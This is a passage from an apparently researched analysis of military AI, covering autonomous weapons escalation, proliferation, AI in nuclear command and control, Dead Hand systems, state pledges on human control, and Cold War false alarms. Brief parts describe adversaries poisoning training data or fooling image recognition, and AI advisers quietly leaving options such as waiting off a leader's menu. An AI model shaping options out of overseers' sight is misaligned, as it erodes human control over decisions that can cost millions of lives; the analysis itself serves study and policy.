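The analogy understates some of the dangers of war. War has no circuit breakers, and deaths can't be reversed as a fall in share prices can. Altmann and Sauer point out that during the Cold War, bombers and missiles took minutes or hours to arrive, which gave officers time to discover that an alarm was false. But fighting also has physical limits that trading lacks, since boats and drones need time to travel and a local force eventually runs out of ammunition. A skirmish between machines becomes a war only if larger forces join in, and in most armies a person still decides whether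 they do. The greatest danger therefore comes from automating several levels of command at once, so that a clash between patrol boats automatically triggers a strike on their harbour.

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which used a wargame to explore such dynamics. They set the game in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause conflicts to escalate just as fast.

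In the RAND wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The designers had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much, but the fighting spread until people died, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that". The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. This is risky because a government that takes people out of the loop to show resolve has fewer ways to stop the machines if the other side misreads the signal. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

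A single exploratory game can reveal a route to escalation that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that route is. The systems in the game were imaginary, and the designers built the scenario to examine machine speed. Different players or rules might have led to less escalation.

Leaders may also see the danger and hold back. A Belfer Center assessment of a possible conflict over Taiwan predicts that senior American policymakers would limit autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can fully inspect how advanced AI models reach their decisions. In a tabletop game that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned vehicles even if China refuses or cheats, Breaking Defense reported. Such rules can prevent some collisions and misunderstandings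 even if only one side follows them.

Restraint may be hard to maintain once a war is under way, though. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than humans can react, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms give an advantage to whoever strikes first, because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are difficult to stop once they arrive from many directions. This argument applies when both sides have swarms. If only one side has them, there is no risk of opposing swarms triggering each other, but the stronger side has less to fear from starting a war.

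### A lower political price for war

Governments that send soldiers abroad have to explain any deaths to the soldiers' families and to voters. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will weaken this restraint. A powerful country could invade a weak one with few casualties of its own, and so face little protest at home. Two strong countries could begin with limited clashes between machines, which seem to carry little risk at first and then escalate.

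Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the basic ethics of war and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. Even then, more people could die in total if wars became more frequent. For example, if machines halved the deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Better technology would make the problem worse, because more capable machines could replace more soldiers.

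Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect people on the weaker side to look for other ways to hurt the aggressor. If they can't kill soldiers on the battlefield, they may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Fewer soldiers would also mean fewer witnesses to report war crimes. The paper therefore recommends that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines.

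That recommendation is hard to defend to a soldier's family. Fewer deaths are good in themselves, and it seems wrong to expose people to danger mainly so that their deaths will discourage politicians. The same machines also help outnumbered countries such as Ukraine resist invasion, and an aggressor might hesitate to attack a small country that could defend itself this way. Casualties also don't restrain every government. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite enormous losses, which suggests that casualties restrain leaders most where they answer to voters.

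States may also find it easier not to retaliate when the aircraft they lose is unmanned. In 2015, Horowitz notes, Pakistan shot down an Indian drone in Kashmir, and Turkey shot down a drone near its border with Syria. Neither incident led to war. A month after shooting down the drone, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber, one of its crew died, and Russia responded with economic sanctions. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

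These cases fit the idea that leaders can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a pilot, but they don't prove it. The incidents differed in many other ways, and the plane whose loss American leaders tolerated during the Cuban missile crisis had a pilot aboard. Governments may also send drones into places where they would never risk a pilot, which creates more incidents. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings whom Altmann and Sauer quote, said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" in other countries. Because losing a drone is less serious than losing a pilot, a government may be more willing to take the first step in a conflict, and the other side's response may feel less urgent.

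In RAND's wargame, the deaths of people raised the stakes sharply, so a clash that destroyed only machines might have been easier to contain. But RAND also found that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack, presumably because a country that puts its own people at risk shows that it is prepared to fight. Replacing crewed forces with machines could therefore make war more likely, even if the machines never provoke anyone.

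RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says existing research suggests that unmanned weapons might influence leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but that their impact remains unclear. The argument that drones make leaders more willing to use force is more convincing for raids and targeted killings, which governments can carry out with a few drones, than for invasions. An invading army has to hold territory and govern the people in it, and drones are poorly suited to that.

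### Spread to small states and armed groups

Nuclear weapons have remained rare partly because they require scarce materials and large, conspicuous factories, which autonomous weapons don't need. Altmann and Sauer note that much of a weapon's autonomy comes from software, which a government can buy, copy or steal, and that civilian industry has driven down the price of sensors. The number of countries developing armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016.

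Controls on advanced computer chips do little to slow this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the V-Bat, an American drone designed for autonomous swarming, needed a chip with about one forty-eighth of the performance at which US export restrictions then began. They think good military training data will be a tighter constraint than hardware. An army can collect pictures of enemy vehicles under many conditions. A small group would struggle to do the same, though it could still build a crude weapon if it didn't care whom the weapon hit.

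*Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024) draws a similar distinction. Armed groups could already build simple autonomous weapons from widely available technology if they saw a benefit. Such weapons are often fragile, and one alone would not change much for a modern army, but large numbers could cause trouble. Even Scharre, who rejected the film's scenario, thought it was too late to keep the underlying technology from terrorists.

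Armed groups have already used drones to serious effect without autonomy. Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State have all flown armed drones. Scharre reported that attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria in early 2018. According to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles got through Saudi Arabia's air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's oil and gas output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility. The drones had probably flown to pre-programmed coordinates without communicating with one another.

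Autonomy would most help a group that has money but few trained members, since the group would no longer need a pilot for every drone. Buying, storing and preparing hundreds of thousands of drones would still be difficult to hide, as Maas and colleagues point out, so the massacre in *Slaughterbots* remains much harder for such a group than for a state. The film's assassinations are a more realistic worry. Altmann and Sauer note that a small drone's payload is enough to kill a political leader, and an assassin needs only a few drones to get through.

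## Where could AI enter nuclear command, and what have states ruled out?

Nuclear weapons are much harder to obtain than drones, and the states that own them govern their use through elaborate systems called *nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3. These systems include the sensors, communication links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. States have used computers in NC3 for decades. A government could add AI to most of NC3 without letting software launch a weapon, so a promise to keep humans in control may apply to nearly all of the system or only a small part of it.

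### Half an hour from launch to impact

A missile fired from a silo in Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. If the attack threatens America's land-based missiles, the president has to launch them before it arrives or accept losing them. The times given here are rough because governments don't publish exact ones.

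Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines in the first minute or so after launch. Software has to distinguish that heat from forest fires, sunlight on clouds and space launches, and AI is well suited to this. Before anyone fires, AI could also search satellite images for mobile launchers leaving their bases. A false detection is serious but usually recoverable, because several people still have to believe it before it leads to a response.

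Over the next few minutes, officers at a warning centre assess whether the attack is real. They count the missiles, wait for radar to confirm the satellite detections, and consider whether an attack makes sense given the political situation. AI could combine this information into a single estimate of the probability of an attack. An error matters more here because the officers may be the last people with the expertise to doubt the alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war with which to train such a system. They would have to use simulations, which contain only the accidents and deceptions that their designers thought to include.

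Between roughly the fifth and tenth minutes, the president joins a call with military commanders and advisers. AI could summarise the warning, draw up response options and predict how the enemy would react to each. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, warn that language models may shape the options reaching decision-makers even where humans still make the decision. People on the call might dispute a bad forecast but fail to notice that the software had left out the option of waiting.

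The US president then has perhaps ten minutes to decide and needs nobody's consent. A wrong decision to launch could kill millions of people within the hour. The president keeps formal authority if software only recommends an answer, but not if it issues the order.

Sending the order takes a few minutes. Codes prove that it came from the president, and several separate networks carry it to the forces. AI could route messages around damaged links, spot intruders or look for weaknesses in the network before an enemy finds them. If a genuine order fails to arrive, the country may be unable to retaliate, but it would be far worse if a forged order passed the checks.

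Finally, the crews check the order and launch. Land-based missiles can leave within minutes, and nobody can recall them in flight. AI could help maintain the missiles or update their flight plans with little danger. Replacing the crews would be more dangerous, since they are the last people able to notice that something is wrong.

Of these tasks, only the president's decision involves launch authority. Detection and assessment are part of warning, drawing up options is part of planning, and delivering the order is part of communications. An error in warning or planning can still lead to a launch, but only if people act on it.

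### What the nuclear powers have disclosed

Governments say little about which of these tasks AI already performs. The European Leadership Network (2025), a group that works on European security, reported that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were considering AI for nuclear operations, including functions that could affect decisions directly or indirectly, to replace ageing equipment and keep up with their rivals. A survey by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the United States has historically published a great deal about its nuclear systems, but China and India only a little, according to the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks' *E-newsletter* (2026). Most public information is therefore about American systems, and the shortage of Chinese publications is not evidence that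 China is limiting its use of AI.

American officials have openly said they want AI in a supporting role. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. In February 2026 a senior defence official told The Washington Post that a human remained in the loop on all decisions about using nuclear weapons, and that no policy under consideration would hand them to AI. These assurances cover the decision itself, but not what software contributes to the warning a president would act on.

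### The case for automation

The simplest argument for using AI is that it could give leaders more time. If software cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would have thirteen minutes to decide instead of ten. Software could also sort signals better and remove some false warnings before they reached anyone senior. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this second benefit shrinks when the adversary has a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort.

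In November 2026, Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto accepted that AI might identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Any time saved by faster assessments would help only if the procedure reserved it for thinking. Commanders who receive assessments sooner may also come to expect answers sooner.

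Another argument for automating retaliation is that it might deter an attack on the leadership. An enemy that killed the president and cut the communications network might hope to escape retaliation, even if many American weapons survived. A machine that could retaliate without the president would remove that hope.

Armed forces worked on this problem long before AI. In June 1950 Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, secretly arranged to take control of atomic bombs if an attack cut him off from both the president and the air force's alternate headquarters. The United States now also keeps airborne command posts that can pass on orders if those on the ground are destroyed. An officer could misuse delegated authority, but such arrangements leave the decision with a person who can hesitate.

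### Perimeter and the American proposal

The Soviet Union went further towards automation with Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, a system built to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system had to be switched on first. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

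According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers deep underground would then have launched small command rockets, which would have flown across the country and set off the launch of all the remaining Soviet missiles. By both accounts Perimeter was only partly automatic, because people performed the launch after a machine determined that the leaders were gone. It is less clear how free the officers were to refuse. They would have been cut off in a bunker with a signal that their country had suffered a nuclear attack, and their whole job was to respond to it.

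Accounts also differ on whether Perimeter still exists. The Bulletin cites reports that it does, while Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may be active in some form. Its purpose is also puzzling, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a secret system cannot deter an enemy. It may have been meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow in any case has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so the system may have made a hasty launch less likely.

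In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself, using responses chosen in advance. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones might leave a president too little time to respond. The proposal appeared on the security website War on the Rocks, where Schwartz and Horowitz later described its aim as deterring nuclear attacks on Washington.

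Critics, including Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College, objected mainly that removing humans could lead to an accidental launch and an unintended nuclear war. The proposal also seems to address a problem that the United States has already reduced by other means. Its *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons able to survive a first attack and retaliate, is mostly on submarines at sea, which don't have to fire within half an hour. The remaining risk is that nobody with the authority and the means to reach the submarines survives. More successors and sturdier radios would address that risk without a machine that can start a war by mistake. A country with few weapons, all in known locations, has a stronger motive to automate, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect that some leaders in that position might be tempted.

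### Are automated threats more believable?

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to take something by force. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Handing the launch decision to a computer would commit the government in a similar way, because fear of destruction wouldn't stop a computer from launching.

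Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments in the United Kingdom. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the first experiment, one group of participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Another group read that AI would launch automatically once Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A third group read a vaguer nuclear threat, which was less credible and less effective than the two explicit threats.

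| | First public study | Second public study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
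| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

The automated threat frightened some members of the public. In the first study, 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. But 42% to 47% still supported military action, so automating the threat did not guarantee a Russian victory. The second study removed the blunt statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible than the ordinary one, but the drop in support for defying it was no longer statistically significant.

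The results from MPs are the most interesting, because politicians would make the real choice, but these results fit the theory poorly. The MPs became less willing to defy Putin even though they thought him no more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation could be true, but the experiment was designed to test a different mechanism. Each MP also read both versions of the threat, in random order, and so could see what had changed.

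Participants in all three studies were told that the system was definitely on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy that had every reason to suspect a bluff, and it could hardly let foreign inspectors examine its launch software. The evidence shows why a reckless leader might be tempted by the tactic, but it is too weak to show that the tactic would work. Schwartz and Horowitz argue firmly against adopting such systems.

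### The pledges, step by step

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel, which doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though "automatic" may refer to a standing order to soldiers rather than a machine.

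Sources disagree on whether Russia has affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* says it has, but Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has made no such pledge. They may disagree about how explicit a statement has to be. Ballawar (2026) reports in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament puts human judgement at the core of nuclear decision-making. Such pledges reserve the decision for humans but don't specify what software may do before and after it.

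The United States, Britain and France have made the broadest promise, which is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The words "informing and executing" extend the promise to the warning and advice before a decision and the order and launch after it. But each government judges for itself which actions are "critical", which weakens the promise. *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reported that in 2024 the State Department official Paul Dean invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

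China has made a narrower commitment. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a notable agreement between rivals, but it covers only the decision itself. Xi discussed AI again with President Donald Trump in 2026.

The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year also provides that AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the advocacy group Encode welcomed the provision as the first American policy on AI in NC3 and said that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The section's heading calls it a "sense of Congress", a form that legislators normally use to express an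 opinion, so it is probably weaker than a ban. The Senate's latest defence bill also has a nuclear clause.

The UN General Assembly has asked for more than any of these states has promised. On 1 December 2025 it adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, which isn't binding, calls for human control and oversight of all of NC3, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

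| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision to use | Sending the order and launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge | Human control of "critical" actions | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Human control | Not mentioned |
| US defence act for 2025 | AI allowed in early warning | Left to the president | Human action required, AI allowed in communications |
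| Resolution 80/23 | Human control and oversight | Software may not initiate it | Human control and oversight |

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Several of the governments that voted against the text had already endorsed its central principle.

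A dislike of international rules may partly explain American opposition to Resolution 80/23, the nuclear text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that when the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, it objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. That objection would apply to the nuclear text too. The United States still supported the principle of human control, and in October 2025 it restated the pledge it shares with Britain and France. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three countries after votes on nuclear texts, presented the existing Non-Proliferation Treaty as the foundation for disarmament. Resolution 80/23 also asks for published doctrines and oversight of entire systems, which any government that guards its nuclear secrets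 would resist. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against both resolutions.

States without nuclear weapons have continued to press nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for this at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

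Perimeter used sensors and software to determine whether the country was under attack and its leaders dead, but officers in a bunker still had to launch the rockets. A government could argue that such a system meets the narrower wording affirmed by Biden and Xi, because a human keeps control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would be harder to argue under the American, British and French pledge, because software would do the work most critical to informing that decision. Even that pledge sets no minimum time for deliberation and doesn't require anyone to check the software's output against a separate source. A president with six minutes to choose between two options on a screen, and an AI estimate of 98% that an attack is under way, would still formally be in control.

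## How could AI raise nuclear risk without controlling a launch?

Lohn and Geist warned in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018) that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a weapon. It could help convince leaders that an attack has begun, or make them doubt that their own weapons would survive one. Maas and colleagues thought armed swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, but saw significantly more potential for one from combining AI with nuclear weapons.

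### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Warning systems produced false alarms long before anyone added AI to them. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. The best-documented American cases date from 1979 and 1980. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. A radar had actually picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

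A more alarming case followed on 9 November 1979. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that collects warning data, was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack when the simulation appeared on the live displays. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that the attack was fake. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

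Officers at other command centres began to notice problems within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes, as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the live displays, and engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

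The next serious alarm made much less sense. At about 2:25 on the morning of 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed.

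Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. In the meantime, a Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific although NORAD had already judged the data false.

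A 46-cent chip caused the fault. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff couldn't see the numbers they were sending out. Three days later, the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines.

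One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the rising numbers.

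Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is less reassured in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The officers could see from the sensor data that there was no attack, yet they kept working through checklists that gave weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. A call to NORAD might not have resolved whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the program had reached its answer.

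One kind of error is also easier to notice than the other. The random twos produced an absurd attack, but the 1979 test scenario looked convincing because people had designed it to look real. A machine-learning system trained on simulated attacks could make the convincing kind of error.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said he felt as if he were sitting in a hot frying pan.

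Petrov doubted the alert for several reasons. He expected an American attack to involve a barrage of missiles, not five, according to Physics Today, and he didn't trust the satellite system. The operators of another warning system told him they had detected nothing. He also found the alert suspiciously strong and clear. It was supposed to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure a real detection could have done so under those circumstances. He called headquarters and reported a malfunction, although he later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm, according to History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov*.

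Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but other people would probably have had to make several mistakes before a missile was launched. Popular accounts often say that he saved the world, and the BBC reported that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. Relations with the United States were also very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. But *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure with further safeguards. After an alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch order technically possible. They would then normally wait to give the order until they detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

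### The base-rate problem

The officers in these cases had good reason to be sceptical, because attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million. The system detects 99.9% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising a false alarm.

Over a billion such days there would be about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 999 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its roughly 11,000 alarms would be real. An officer who heard that the system was "99.9% accurate" might easily conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real.

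If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in a million, there would be only 1,000 false alarms in a billion days, and about 50% of alarms would be real. Improving the detection rate from 99.9% to 100% would barely change that share, because it would add just one real alarm to the 999.

These assumed rates are generous. At a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 days, a system would raise one every 274 years, but the United States had several serious false alarms within eight months. If a false alarm occurred once a year and the other assumptions stayed the same, fewer than 1 in 2,700 alarms would be real.

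In a crisis, the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds, known as the *prior*, is higher. The same alarm then means something quite different:

| Chance of an attack that day | Alarm is real, if false alarms are 1 in 100,000 | Alarm is real, if false alarms are 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

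Nobody knows the true prior probability of an attack, so leaders have to rely on their own estimates, which fear can distort. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's "main objective" from 1981 was to avoid missing Western preparations for a nuclear strike, and by 1983 senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that NATO exercises could hide one. If the true chance of attack was still 1 in a million but a frightened leader put it at 1 in 1,000, he would think an alarm was 99% likely to be real when the true probability was only 9%.

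The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says officers were sceptical of the November 1979 alarm because tension was low. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, thinks officials might have launched bombers, or done something worse, if relations had been more strained or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm. A crisis brings more missile tests, troop movements and aircraft on alert, so it may increase false alarms just as people become more likely to believe them.

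An AI system that estimates the probability of an attack needs a prior, meaning an assumption about how likely an attack was before the warning data arrived. Its designers may set the prior, or the system may learn it from training data. If half of the simulated days in its training data contained an attack, the system could overestimate the risk on ordinary days unless engineers corrected for this. A president who saw "98%" on a screen would need to know the prior to judge that figure, but would have only minutes to ask about it.

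### Testing a system for an attack that has never happened

Engineers can train warning systems on the many test launches that satellites and radars have observed, but they have only simulations of a large nuclear attack. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study based on three workshops with AI and nuclear specialists, points out that human officers learn from the same simulations and war games. Still, officers can reason about an opponent's motives in a situation they have never practised, as Petrov did when he asked himself why anyone would start a war with five missiles.

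Proving that false alarms are rare enough would also take an extremely long time. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident only that its daily rate is below about 3/n. To show a daily rate below 1 in a million, they would need three million days without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. They can test many components faster than that, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from components interacting in ways nobody had expected.

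An adversary may also try to deceive the system. Geist and Lohn describe how changes too small for a person to see can make image-recognition software misidentify a picture. An enemy could also corrupt the training data, or behave misleadingly for years so that the software learned the wrong lesson. For example, a country might hold large missile exercises every autumn until a rival's system learned to treat them as routine. The first country might then believe, perhaps wrongly, that it could attack without setting off the alarm. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry in 1980 when they asked whether officers could recognise a real attack if false data came first.

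### Using AI to check the sensors

AI could also make false alarms less common, and Geist and Lohn list more reliable early warning among its possible benefits. Software could continuously compare satellite and radar data and flag discrepancies faster than a tired officer could. It could also learn to recognise unusual reflections from clouds, or flag a report that 220 missiles had landed as false if nobody had seen them in flight.

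Independent checks greatly reduce the chance that a false alarm will be confirmed. Suppose that satellites and radars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, and that their errors are unrelated. The chance that both raise one on the same day is 1 in a million. But if a single program processes both sets of data before anyone sees them, one fault in that program can make both appear to confirm an attack.

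In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the mistakes because they could look at the sensor data separately from NORAD's processed picture. An AI system that replaced the separate displays with a single assessment would remove that protection, but one that worked alongside them could add to it. Some of the best improvements don't need AI. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its line-checking message so that it no longer looked like an attack report, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

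When Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to Carter on the June alarms, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. A much more reliable system could cause the opposite error, in which officers believe a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million days, an officer would have only about a 1% chance of encountering a false alarm in a thirty-year career. If an alarm did sound in peacetime, it would still have a 50% chance of being false, but an officer who had never known the system to be wrong might believe it because of automation bias.

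Participants in the RAND workshops expected the greatest danger just after armed forces adopted a new AI capability, before those forces had learned its limits. They thought such systems might eventually make fewer errors than people and so reduce the risk. A government could run new software alongside the old procedures for years, without letting it influence any alert, and study every case where the results differed. That would expose many ordinary faults, but it couldn't show how the software would perform in an actual attack.

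### Finding missile launchers that move

A false alarm is most dangerous when a country believes it must launch before enemy missiles arrive. Soviet leaders could plan to wait for explosions before launching because they expected some of their weapons to survive. According to Podvig, one Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that thought an enemy could use AI to find nearly all of its launchers would have a reason to launch on warning of an attack instead.

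A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries a missile by road or rail and relies on an enemy not knowing where it is. An old satellite photograph is of little use for attacking it. A launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres five minutes after it was last seen. That area grows with the square of the time, so after half an hour it would be more than 1,250 square kilometres.

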